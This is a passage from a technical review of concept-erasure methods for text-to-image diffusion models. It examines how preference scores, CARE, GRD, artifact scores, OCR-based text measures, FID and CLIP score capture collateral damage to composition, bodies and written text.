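| MACE | −1.403 | 83% | 19.562 | 87% |

These percentages are rough, because averages don't show how the differences vary from prompt to prompt, but they make the two scales comparable. On both scales, MACE and Selective Amnesia badly damage pictures for ordinary captions, ESD does moderate harm, and the other four do little.

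The two models' scores differ on smaller points. UCE scores above the base model in every category on ImageReward, but only for artists' styles on PickScore, so its apparent improvement is doubtful.

ImageReward and PickScore also give different results for Selective Amnesia when the target is a character. Selective Amnesia scores close to MACE on ImageReward (−0.028 against −0.007) but well below it on PickScore (20.542 against 21.297). By the same conversion, people would prefer the base model's picture to Selective Amnesia's 55% of the time according to ImageReward and 72% according to PickScore. A paper's conclusion about how much damage the method does could therefore depend on which of the two scores it reported.

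### Why UCE looks harmless in one study and damaging in another

Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods for erasing unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 10,000 COCO captions. In their main comparison, UCE scored −0.76 on ImageReward and MACE scored −1.88. Moon and colleagues also found a large loss for MACE, but their score for UCE was 0.190, almost one point higher.

The studies use different base models and captions, but these differences can't explain most of this gap. Chen and colleagues also ran UCE with shorter keyword lists on the same base model and captions, and it scored close to its result in the other study. Their full list has 14 keywords: four for nudity (such as "genitalia" and "seductive"), five for violence (such as "weapons" and "corpse") and five for horror (such as "exposed bone" and "distorted face").

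The short lists contain only "nudity" for one theme, "violence" and "blood" for another, and "horror" and "human flesh" for the third. MACE also needs pictures of the target, so its column shows results with 200 training pictures for each theme and 600 for all three together. ESD-x is the version of ESD that trains only the cross-attention layers.

| Target | UCE, short list | UCE, full list | ESD-x, full list | MACE |
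|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Violence | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Horror | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| All three | not tested | −0.76 | −0.17 | −1.88 |

UCE's ImageReward score is between 0.14 and 0.18 with one or two keywords, between 0.02 and 0.10 with four or five, and −0.76 with all 14. Its CLIP score also drops, from 26.27 with "nudity" alone to 23.58 with all 14 keywords, so the decline is not limited to ImageReward.

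The study gives no ImageReward score for the unmodified model, but SPM changes the model very little and scores about 0.10 throughout, so its score can serve as a rough baseline. Against that baseline, UCE's losses from erasing each of the three themes separately, with its full list, add up to about 0.16, while erasing all three together lowered the score by 0.86. Even if the baseline is UCE's own best score, 0.18, the combined loss is more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

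UCE's formula suggests why a longer list does more harm, since the pushes that the keywords give to every other word add up. Suppose that the keywords are unrelated to each other, that each has a similarity of 0.2 to some harmless word, and that their pushes have equal strength and point in unrelated directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no retain set, the total push on the harmless word, as a share of one keyword's full shift, is

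$$\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{1+\lambda}$$

for $n$ keywords. That is 0.18 for one keyword, 0.36 for four and 0.68 for 14. Real keywords are related, so this shows only the direction of the effect, and the measured loss grew faster than the formula would suggest.

The kind of keyword may matter too. COCO captions often describe people, and phrases such as "distorted face" and "human flesh" are probably closer to those descriptions than a painter's name is. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 painters with UCE, the CLIP score fell by only about one point, whereas erasing these 14 keywords lowered it by more than two. But the experiment with painters also used a retain set of other painters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of words. A better test would compare erasing 14 keywords for nudity alone with erasing 14 keywords spread over three themes.

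Moon and colleagues say they erased all three kinds of unsafe content with UCE's original settings, but their description of those settings doesn't list the keywords. If they used only the names of the three kinds, the short list would explain the high score and help explain why UCE erased so little. After erasure, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 51.5% to 51.4%, disturbing pictures from 70.9% to 61.4%, and violent ones from 71.8% to 68.2%.

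UCE's erasure was also weak on I2P, the easier prompt set that most papers use, so difficult prompts don't fully explain the problem. On I2P, 35.6% of UCE's pictures were unsafe, compared with 33.9% for the base model. The classifier flags any kind of inappropriate content, so it could miss a reduction in nudity alone. Still, the UCE model with the good ImageReward score in this study was about as unsafe as the base model.

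In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, erasing only the word "nudity" cut nudity on I2P by 49% while ImageReward stayed at 0.16. Erasing all 14 keywords cut unsafe pictures of every kind by only 23% on the same prompts. The two percentages measure different things, but the longer list did far more damage without making the model safe. For UCE, erasing a few well-chosen words seems better than listing everything that might be unsafe.

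MACE's results also depend on how much it has to erase. Its score for nudity was −0.69 whether it trained on 20, 200 or 1,000 pictures, but fell to −1.88 when the target included violence and horror. Moon and colleagues combined two lists of keywords for MACE's unsafe-content model, which may partly explain that model's score of −1.403. More training pictures lowered the scores of some other methods, including SalUn, whose score fell from 0.05 with 20 pictures of nudity to −0.21 with 1,000.

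### Does a good preference score mean that composition survived?

Composition can get worse even when the preference score stays high. The table below lists Chen and colleagues' results for erasing nudity alone next to the losses Koma and colleagues measured on T2I-CompBench++. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but each trained its own erased models. The ImageReward scores are for models erased using the single keyword "nudity" or, for SalUn and MACE, 200 training pictures.

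| Method | ImageReward on COCO captions | Loss on T2I-CompBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.16 | close to none |
| ESD | 0.14 or 0.00, depending on the layers trained | about 10% |
| SPM | 0.11 | none |
| SalUn | −0.09 | about half |
| AdvUnlearn | −0.60 | 37% |
| MACE | −0.69 | 17% |

ImageReward gives the least damaging methods better scores than AdvUnlearn and MACE. But it also gives SalUn a much better score than MACE, even though SalUn lost far more compositional skill. Differences between the trained models could account for this. The AdvUnlearn result is easier to interpret because it is consistent with evidence from VQAScore and T2I-CompBench++ that the method does substantial harm.

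A smaller loss can go undetected by ImageReward, as happened with UCE. In Koma and colleagues' tests, UCE made the model somewhat worse at drawing two objects and placing them. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues found any sign of harm in ImageReward scores when UCE erased only a few words.

One reason is that a preference score combines appearance and prompt-following in a single number. If an erased model draws four glossy apples for "three apples on a table", better lighting may offset the extra apple in the score. Kirstain and colleagues noticed this with PickScore, which often chose more attractive pictures than CLIP did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well. With the harmlessness ratings behind ImageReward, an erased model given an unsafe prompt could also gain points for leaving out the nudity and lose them for not matching the text.

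The captions also seldom require an exact number of objects or a particular arrangement, so a model can lose those skills without losing many points. Kirstain and colleagues recommend prompts from real users instead, because people mostly want to generate things that a camera could not capture. Those prompts would make the test more realistic but would not necessarily include more counts or positions. To measure composition, researchers could use the preference models to score images generated from GenEval or T2I-CompBench++ prompts.

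Even with suitable prompts, a preference model may not detect every kind of mistake. HPSv2, for example, may penalise wrong counts too weakly, which would explain why SafeDiffusion-R1 did not improve at counting, though the training method could also be responsible.

### Whose preferences?

The scores also reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the choices. ImageReward's annotators worked for a data company and followed written rules for weighing one fault against another, while PickScore's users came from social media and judged pictures for their own prompts. PickScore predicted its users' choices with 70.5% accuracy. ImageReward reached 61.1%, barely above the 60.8% of an ordinary CLIP model, so learning from its own annotators hardly helped it predict the choices of PickScore's users. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test because ties earn partial credit.

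Tastes can also differ within a group. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the Pick-a-Pic data to fit personalised rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded choices. If an erasure method makes pictures look less like glossy digital art, some people might prefer the change even though it would lower the average score.

Researchers could test preference models directly with pairs of pictures for the same GenEval prompt, one correct and one with a known error, such as a fourth apple or two swapped colours. The share of pairs in which the correct picture scores higher would show how well a preference model detects each kind of error. Researchers could run the same pairs through ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and newer models such as *HPSv3* (2025). The pairs would include pictures from both the base model and its erased versions, because erased models may produce faults that were rare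 in the preference models' training data.

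## Are bodies and written text damaged, and who has measured it?

GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ do not test how well a model draws bodies or writes legible words, and erasure could damage either ability. For bodies, there are three things to check after nudity erasure: whether people still appear, whether harmless parts of their bodies still appear, and whether the model draws them correctly. Researchers have measured the first two fairly directly. The closest test of anatomy is a general score for visible distortions, and its published results are mainly for animals. Tests of written text are informative only on newer models, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly write legible words even before erasure.

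### Do people still appear?

Kim and colleagues designed the CARE score to answer this. The name stands for "co-occurring associated retained concepts", meaning harmless things that usually appear together with the target, such as people with nudity or stars with Van Gogh's style. The erased model draws pictures from prompts that name the harmless concept $w^*$. CLIP then compares each of the $S$ pictures, $x_s$, with $w^*$ and with a set $O$ of COCO object names:

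$$\text{CARE} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{CLIP}(x_s, w^*) = \max_{w \in \{w^*\}\cup O} \text{CLIP}(x_s, w)\right]$$

A score of 0.90 for "person" means "person" was the best label for 90% of the pictures. The prompts all follow the pattern of "a person depicted in plain profile portrait", with different adjectives and angles.

The table shows the results for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased. The last column gives the share of pictures with explicit nudity, based on five pictures for each of 88 of the most explicit I2P prompts.

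| Model | CARE score for "person" | Explicit nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.97 | 35.2% |
| SPM | 0.96 | 14.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.95 | 32.7% |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.0% |
| ESD | 0.89 | 3.2% |
| UCE | 0.83 | 2.3% |
| RECE | 0.83 | 0.9% |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 23.6% |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.0% |

MACE removed all the nudity the detector could find and still drew people almost as often as the base model, so erasing nudity does not have to erase people. ReCARE did about as well, but its retain set includes "person", the word the test uses. STEREO, which learns new tokens that bring nudity back and then trains against them, removed the nudity but also nearly all recognisable people.

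Human judges also checked the pictures for people, stars and fresh water (the concept paired with the tench). Across targets and methods, the CARE score had a correlation of 0.905 with their counts. STEREO was an exception. The judges could make out figures in its pictures, but the figures were so degraded that CLIP often assigned another label. A low score can therefore mean that the person is missing or very badly drawn.

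The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The table gives UCE and RECE the same CLIP-based score, 0.83, but elsewhere the same paper gives 0.91 for UCE and 0.96 for RECE. The AdvUnlearn result is also doubtful. It reverses when SigLIP replaces CLIP. In addition, the AdvUnlearn model produced nudity in 23.6% of pictures for unaltered prompts but in only 1.2% under an attack designed to bring nudity back. An attack should raise that figure, so one of the two percentages may be wrong.

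Small changes in training can greatly affect whether a model can still draw people. Kim and colleagues retrained STEREO with different anchors, the harmless concepts that guide the erasure, and ran an object detector on pictures generated from the prompt "a person". It found a person in 44% of pictures when the anchors were ImageNet labels, 64% when the anchor was "person" and 92% when it was "figure". Results for STEREO therefore depend heavily on the wording of the anchors, which has little to do with the method itself.

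The score also varies with the erased concept. MACE kept people in 95% of pictures after erasing nudity, but after it erased Van Gogh's style, "stars" was the best label for only 5% of the pictures that should have shown stars.

### Do harmless body parts still appear?

A model can still draw people but avoid showing their feet or bellies. Chen and colleagues measure this with the genital ratio difference (GRD). They use NudeNet, a detector for exposed body parts, to count the parts in pictures from the base model and the erased model. The erasure proportion (EP) is the share of detections that disappear:

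$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{base}} - N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{GRD} = \text{EP}_{\text{genital}} - \text{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

The "genital" group includes breasts and buttocks as well as genitalia. The other group includes feet, armpits and bellies. If a method removes 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, its GRD is 10 percentage points. A higher value means the erasure is more selective.

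| Method | GRD |
|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 12.0% |
| ESD-x | 10.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1% |
| Ablating Concepts | 8.1% |
| SPM | 6.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 6.0% |
| SDID | 5.4% |
| Negative prompt | 5.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 3.8% |
| MACE | 3.5% |
| UCE | 3.4% |
| ESD-u | −0.3% |
| SalUn | −6.4% |

Even the best of these values is low. At its medium setting, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced nude pictures on I2P by 67%. If it reduced detections of genital parts by about as much, it also removed roughly 55% of the exposed feet, armpits and bellies. At the maximum setting, the same rough calculation gives 97% for genital parts and 93% for the harmless ones. SalUn's value is negative because it suppressed harmless parts more than genital parts.

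A low GRD does not necessarily mean damage, however, because NudeNet counts only exposed parts. A model that dresses a naked figure in a coat and boots hides the belly and feet along with everything else. The next table gives illustrative values for four erased models:

| What the erased model does | Genital parts removed | Other parts removed | GRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes almost nothing | 5% | 5% | 0% |
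| Dresses every figure from head to toe | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Stops drawing people | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Puts every figure in swimwear | 95% | 20% | 75% |

The first three models differ greatly but have the same GRD. Publishing the two erasure proportions alongside the difference would distinguish the model that changes nothing from the other two, and a CARE score would distinguish dressed figures from missing ones. AdvUnlearn shows why both measures are necessary, since it has one of the best GRD values and one of the worst CARE scores.

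GRD also does not measure whether anatomy is correct. A foot with seven toes counts as a foot if NudeNet recognises it, and an arm that bends the wrong way does not affect the score if the armpit is visible.

Kim and colleagues' counts of exposed body parts give a more concrete example of poor selectivity. In the base model's pictures for all 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 11 bare male chests and 49 cases of male genitalia. Six of the ten erased versions (ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn, AGE, STEREO and ReCARE) produced no bare male chests, but each still produced between 9 and 29 cases of male genitalia. In these six, erasure removed bare male chests, which most people would accept in a beach picture, more completely than the genitalia it was meant to remove. The base count of 11 is small, but six zeros are unlikely to be chance.

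### Does the model draw bodies correctly?

The closest available evidence comes from EraseBench, which tests concepts related to the target. Amara and colleagues scored its pictures with Rich Automatic Human Feedback (RAHF), a model trained on detailed human comments about generated pictures. RAHF gives each picture an artifact score, where a higher value means fewer visible distortions, and a separate score for aesthetic appeal. These are the artifact scores for related concepts after four erasures:

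| Model | "Cat" erased | "Goat" erased | "Goldfish" erased | "Lock" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.7 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| UCE | 72.4 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| MACE | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 74.6 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 66.2 |

All three methods made distortions worse in every case. The smallest loss was about six points, for UCE after erasing "lock". Most surprisingly, UCE lost about 15 points after erasing "cat", slightly more than MACE and AdvUnlearn, although it did the least harm in most other tests. It had lost only 3.4 points on EraseBench's question-answering test. An erased model can evidently still draw a tiger well enough to pass a question about whether the image contains one, even if the tiger is misshapen.

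A picture can also be attractive without being correct. After "lock" was erased, the aesthetic scores for all three methods were about the same as or slightly higher than the base model's (76.8 to 78.5, against 76.7), but the artifact scores fell.

Amara and colleagues also had 11 people from their own institution compare pictures side by side. Each judge saw 50 pairs, with one picture from the base model and one from a model erased with UCE, in random order. For each pair, they chose which picture had better overall quality, which had fewer distortions and which matched its label better, or gave a neutral answer, for a total of 1,650 answers. The judges preferred the base model on quality and distortions but were closer to neutral on label match. Nine other people made similar comparisons for AdvUnlearn, and most preferred the base model on all three questions. The human results support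 the artifact scores, especially for UCE, whose main fault seems to be poor drawing rather than missing content.

It is unclear how much of this concerns bodies. Amara and colleagues noticed misaligned body parts in pictures of animals, along with cropped subjects, nonsensical text and a lack of sharpness. They did not count these problems separately, and the artifact score combines them all. EraseBench includes nudity among its targets, but the related concept it checks is the armless Venus de Milo statue.

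None of these tests scores hands, limbs or faces on an erased model. A dedicated test may exist, but Koma and colleagues' comparison of seventeen erased versions did not include one either. We therefore don't know whether nudity erasure makes a model draw extra fingers or twisted arms more often.

Researchers could build such a test without much difficulty by having the base model and the erased model draw clothed people from the same prompts, such as "a woman playing the piano", and the same random seeds. Human judges would first mark whether a person appears, then check the limbs, hands and face only in pictures where one does. Otherwise, a model that draws no people could be scored as having either terrible anatomy or no anatomical errors. RAHF could also help because it produces a heatmap of distorted regions, which researchers could compare with the positions of hands and faces. Stable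 Diffusion 1.4 often draws hands badly even before erasure, so a loss would be easier to measure with a newer base model.

### How do researchers measure written text?

To test writing, researchers ask for a picture with a particular word in it, then read the letters in the image with optical character recognition (OCR) software. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the makers of SafeDiffusion-R1, uses this method in a benchmark called ToxicBench. The team built it to help stop generators from writing insults, slurs and sexual terms on signs and T-shirts. ToxicBench combines 218 prompt templates, such as a little panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words, 100 of them reserved for testing. GPT-4 supplied a harmless counterpart for each word, for example "stuff bag" for "scumbag".

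A good method should make the offensive words unreadable and leave the harmless ones legible. ToxicBench compares pictures made before and after the change with the same prompts and seeds, using three main measures of text:

- The F1 score combines precision, the share of the characters read by the OCR program that belong to the requested word, with recall, the share of the word's characters that the program found. It equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.
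- Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.
- N-gram Levenshtein distance compares the requested text with every short run of neighbouring words in the picture and keeps the lowest distance. It avoids penalising a model for adding other text around the right word.

Suppose the prompt is for a sign that reads "OPEN". The F1 scores below are calculated on the assumption that letter order does not matter, since the definition does not mention it.

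| Text in the picture | F1 | Levenshtein distance | N-gram distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| OPFN | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| NOPE | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| OPEN 24H | 0.73 | 4 | 0 |

No single measure is enough to assess written text. A wrong word can get a perfect F1 score, and a correct sign that also lists opening hours scores worse on plain Levenshtein distance than a misspelled sign without them.

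The choice of OCR program also matters. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) used EasyOCR, a conventional program, because multimodal models tended to guess words from the rest of the scene, even when the words were not there. ToxicBench also uses EasyOCR. A VQA model like those used to score TIFA could make the same mistake, for example by reading "OPEN" on a shop door covered in scribbles.

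### What happened to harmless words?

Kumar and colleagues tested three existing methods, AURA, Safe-CLIP and ESD, and their own, NSFW-Intervention. AURA, a technique from language models, finds the neurons that respond most to toxic text and weakens them. Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP so that unsafe prompts produce the encodings of safe ones. NSFW-Intervention trains the text encoders to treat each offensive word as its harmless counterpart. They applied these three methods to Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model that renders text well. They applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 1.4 because ESD is incompatible with how the newer model removes noise. The F1 scores are percentages.

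| Method | F1, harmless words | F1, offensive words | Rise in n-gram distance, harmless | Rise in n-gram distance, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| NSFW-Intervention | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| ESD (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 | 2.10 | 3.30 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, the F1 score for harmless words fell by between 24 and 32 points. After AURA, a sign that should have read "Spread Joy" had no "r", and "Knowledge is Power" had extra o's. The CLIP score for the same harmless prompts fell by less than half a point from about 92.

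ESD's much smaller loss of five points is a floor effect, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced no coherent text before or after the erasure. Its starting score of 33.2 came from scattered letters that happened to match. Kumar and colleagues warn that ESD's apparently good balance is probably due to the poor starting quality.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their own method works best because it disrupts offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. N-gram distance supports this, rising by 2.05 for offensive words and 0.75 for harmless ones. But F1 fell more for harmless words (30 points) than for offensive ones (about 23), and plain Levenshtein distance rose by roughly 4.6 for both. The paper's tuning experiments also give little sign of selectivity, since offensive words ended up with a higher F1 score than harmless ones in eight of the 13 training settings. N-gram distance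 may still be the most relevant measure because it ignores surplus text, but one favourable measure out of three is weak support for the claim.

Some of the printed numbers are also inconsistent. In the table, Safe-CLIP's n-gram distance for harmless words falls from 1.70 to 1.05, which would be an improvement, but the change is listed as a rise of 2.75. The large falls in F1 are more reliable evidence than small differences between methods.

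AURA's results on other generators make the lack of selectivity clearer. The table gives F1 scores when AURA acts on the attention layers:

| Generator | Harmless words | Offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 99.3 → 96.0 | 97.4 → 95.8 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 84.3 → 82.1 | 84.4 → 81.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 43.7 → 35.8 | 42.5 → 34.7 |
| Infinity | 77.8 → 64.7 | 76.1 → 64.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |

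Harmless and offensive words degraded by similar amounts on every generator. Where harmless text survived, as on FLUX, the insults survived too. AURA apparently weakens the general ability to write rather than suppressing particular words.

### Could an erasure method leave writing alone?

Staniszewski and colleagues found that in three image generators, a small part of the model determines which words appear in the image. They ran each model on a prompt for a sign with one word and saved the keys and values that the prompt's tokens produced in each attention layer. They then ran a prompt for a sign with a different word and replaced the keys and values in one layer at a time with the saved ones. If the sign then showed the first word, that layer controlled the text. One of 24 attention layers controlled the text in Stable Diffusion 3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and three of 70 in Stable Diffusion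 XL. These layers hold 0.2% to 0.6% of each model's parameters.

This suggests that methods such as UCE could, as a simple precaution, leave the layers that control text unedited when the target is not text. The idea is untested and might not be enough, because the experiment only shows which layers choose the word, and drawing clear letters may depend on many others. Staniszewski and colleagues also use the replacement technique to stop a model from writing toxic words, but in Stable Diffusion 3 the replacement word had a lower F1 score (0.33) than the original (0.54).

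All these experiments target text itself, so they do not show whether erasing nudity, a painter's style or a cartoon character makes a model worse at writing. Published OCR tests of that question appear to be very rare, although suitable erased models already exist. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that its method, CeFlune, removed six concepts with an average success rate of 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2% on FLUX. Its comparison of how well different methods preserve other concepts uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which already writes too badly to get much worse. Running ToxicBench's harmless prompts on the erased versions of FLUX would be a better test, because the unmodified model scores above 99% and even a small loss would show.

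## Do FID and CLIP score miss the damage?

FID often misses a moderate loss of compositional skill. CLIP score does better than its reputation suggests. It ranks the nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in roughly the same order as composition scores do, but it falls by much less and does not show which skill a model has lost. Both FID and CLIP score change sharply when a model collapses.

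### Why the two numbers might miss it

FID is calculated only from the mean and covariance of the pictures' features, without using the prompts. Shuffling 10,000 pictures among their 10,000 captions, so that a caption about a bus came with a picture of a cake, would not change FID. A model could therefore have an excellent FID and a GenEval score near zero.

CLIP score compares each picture with its own prompt, so shuffling the pictures would lower it. The usual criticism is that CLIP recognises the things in a picture but is poor at judging their number and arrangement. For example, "a green banana and a brown dog" and "a brown banana and a green dog" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Direct evidence is mixed. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison with human answers, CLIP did clearly worse than GenEval on position but almost as well on attribute binding.

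Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, reject both measures for judging erasure. They erased the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four methods, and all four removed it from the sample pictures. On prompts for the tower, ESD had the lowest CLIP score, 0.111, compared with 0.190 to 0.213 for the other three. But ESD's pictures had nothing to do with the prompt, so its lower score did not mean it had done better. This objection applies to prompts for the erased concept. On prompts for Tokyo Tower, which should have survived, ESD's score fell from 0.283 to 0.177, so CLIP score did reflect the damage there.

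### FID and composition in the same erased models

Koma and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 COCO captions for the same 17 versions they tested on T2I-CompBench++. The table shows some of the most telling cases. EAP is a fine-tuning method designed to protect the concepts most at risk.

| Model | FID | Change in 2D position | Change in T2I-CompBench++ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.87 | | |
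| EAP | 17.46 | −40% | −7% |
| RECE | 17.78 | −28% | −5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | −56% | −37% |
| ResAlign-u | 18.49 | −11% | −3% |
| SalUn | 22.97 | −76% | −48% |
| Scissorhands | 49.49 | −98% | −63% |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | −100% | −84% |

EAP and RECE have a slightly better FID than the base model, although both lost much of their ability to place objects. AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have nearly the same FID, but AdvUnlearn lost about thirteen times as much of its compositional skill. AdvUnlearn tends to leave out the first objects in a prompt, and a missing object doesn't necessarily raise FID if the picture still looks natural.

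FID rises when a model collapses, as the last two rows show. Across all 17 versions, the rank correlation between FID and the drop in T2I-CompBench++ score is 0.60. Without SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, it falls to 0.28. With 14 versions, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in three even if the two rankings were unrelated. FID can therefore identify a broken model but is little help in choosing among the others.

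FID tracks the damage more closely in a second set of results. In the SafeDiffusion-R1 paper, Kumar and colleagues give FIDs on 3,000 COCO captions for seven other nudity-erased versions. From best to worst FID, they are UCE, SPM, Forget-Me-Not, ESD, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff. Ranking them from smallest to largest loss on T2I-CompBench++ in Koma and colleagues' study gives the same order. But three of the seven are the near-collapsed models, and the list leaves out EAP, RECE and AdvUnlearn, the methods for which FID was most misleading.

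### CLIP score depends on the prompts

Koma and colleagues also computed CLIP scores on harmless prompts from Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal. They chose prompts close to the target, such as "a man" when the target is "a naked man". The drop in CLIP score and the drop on T2I-CompBench++ have a rank correlation of 0.89 across all 17 versions, and still about 0.8 without the three that nearly collapsed. The claim that CLIP score misses compositional damage is therefore too strong for these models.

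The next table separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the metric. The first column comes from *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, which uses 200 COCO captions. The other columns come from Koma and colleagues, who used BLIP to score the harmless versions of I2P prompts. Each figure is the change from the same study's base model.

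| Method | CLIP score, COCO | CLIP score, Six-CD | BLIP, harmless I2P | T2I-CompBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0% | −2% | −3% | 0% |
| UCE | 0% | −2% | −2% | +1% |
| RECE | 0% | −5% | −12% | −5% |
| ESD | −3% | −10% | −9% | −10% |
| AdvUnlearn | −8% | −23% | −64% | −37% |
| SalUn | −10% | −19% | −74% | −48% |

AdvUnlearn's CLIP score falls by 8% on everyday captions and by 23% on prompts near the target. On similar prompts, the loss is 64% when measured with BLIP instead of CLIP. A paper that reports only CLIP score on COCO would therefore understate the damage through both its choice of prompts and its choice of metric. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different trained versions and settings.

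Damage looks smaller in CLIP score partly because the score does not fall to zero when a picture has little to do with its prompt. EraseDiff scored 0.140 on Six-CD, or 57% of the base model's 0.247, after losing 84% of its compositional skill. If 0.140 is about as low as the score can go, the usable range is 0.107, and AdvUnlearn's drop of 0.058 is more than half of it. Papers could make CLIP scores easier to interpret by also reporting the score for randomly mismatched pictures and prompts as a lower reference point.

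The erased concept also matters. When *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested AdvUnlearn and SalUn on five other targets, such as Van Gogh's style and parachutes, CLIP scores on COCO stayed between 25.45 and 26.16, close to the base model's 25.75. Erasing nudity may do unusually severe damage, or the COCO captions may be too easy to reveal smaller losses. Running GenEval on the same models would help distinguish these explanations.

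### CLIP score inside T2I-CompBench++

CLIP score's compressed scale also affects one of Koma and colleagues' conclusions. They describe non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, as the most stable skill, with an average loss of 6.6%. They evidently measured this skill with CLIP score, because T2I-CompBench++ uses it for this category by default and their base score of 0.308 matches the one Huang and colleagues obtained with it.

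EraseDiff lost 97% of its score for colour but only 36% of its score for non-spatial relations, ending at 0.197. It is unlikely that a model that had stopped responding to most prompts could still draw people talking to each other. If 0.197 is close to the lowest possible score, the average loss across the 17 versions is

$$\frac{0.308 - 0.288}{0.308 - 0.197} \approx 18\%$$

This is close to the 20% loss for 3D position. The calculation is rough, because EraseDiff may have kept some of the skill and the other scorers also have limits. Even so, non-spatial relations appear stable at least partly because of the metric.

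CLIP score also makes up a third of the score for complex prompts, and it raises the averages of badly damaged models. Nearly half of EraseDiff's total across the eight categories comes from non-spatial relations.

### A better FID with fewer surviving concepts

Moon and colleagues found similar mismatches with targets other than nudity. After MACE erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID improved from 13.20 to 12.98 while ImageReward fell from 0.172 to 0.010. The drop in ImageReward is modest, equivalent to people choosing the base model's picture about 54% of the time. The loss was more serious for concepts near the target, where the share of correct pictures fell from 48% to 24%. FID also improved after MACE erased styles and characters, and results for nearby concepts again got worse.

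One of these losses involved colour. After MACE erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the model drew a recognisable banana in four out of ten pictures, down from eight out of ten. Moon and colleagues show some bananas in the wrong colour and conclude that colour features had disappeared along with Pikachu.

The distance from the base model's own pictures, which Moon and colleagues call FID-SD, gives a fairer result. Averaged over all targets, MACE has the best FID of the seven methods but only the fifth-best FID-SD. When every erased model counts equally, the rank correlation with average ImageReward is about 0.8 for FID-SD and 0.3 for FID. Seven methods are too few to settle which measure is better, but FID-SD takes little compute. Like FID, however, it doesn't detect shuffled pictures.

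*Differential Vector Erasure* includes a similar case on FLUX.1-dev, a newer flow-matching model. When four methods each erased three kinds of object at a time, accuracy for other objects fell from about 88% to between 56% and 72%. FID improved for three of the methods and worsened only from 115.3 to 116.5 for the fourth, while the CLIP score fell by 1% to 5%. FID on 480 captions is noisy, and COCO captions may seldom mention the objects whose accuracy fell, so the choice of prompts could explain part of the mismatch between accuracy and these two scores.

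Small differences in FID are hard to interpret. *FlowErase-RL* erased one object at a time from FLUX.1 schnell, which had an FID of 43.6 in that test before any erasure. The FID was 38.9 after erasing the garbage truck and 51.0 after erasing the gas pump, although the model kept about 98% of its accuracy for other objects both times. The same paper reports an FID of 23.7 for Differential Vector Erasure, which kept only 19% of that accuracy. This large improvement over the base model probably comes from a difference in procedure, since 23.7 is close to the FIDs in the paper's separate nudity test. Differential Vector Erasure also preserved other objects far better in its designers' own tests, which used a different version of FLUX.

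### A worse FID with a better GenEval score

FID can also suggest damage where composition has improved. SafeDiffusion-R1's FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, while its GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8% after training that included GenEval-like prompts. Its CLIP score hardly moved, from 0.313 to 0.311. By FID alone, SafeDiffusion-R1 would look much worse than RECE, even though RECE lost 3.7 points on GenEval.

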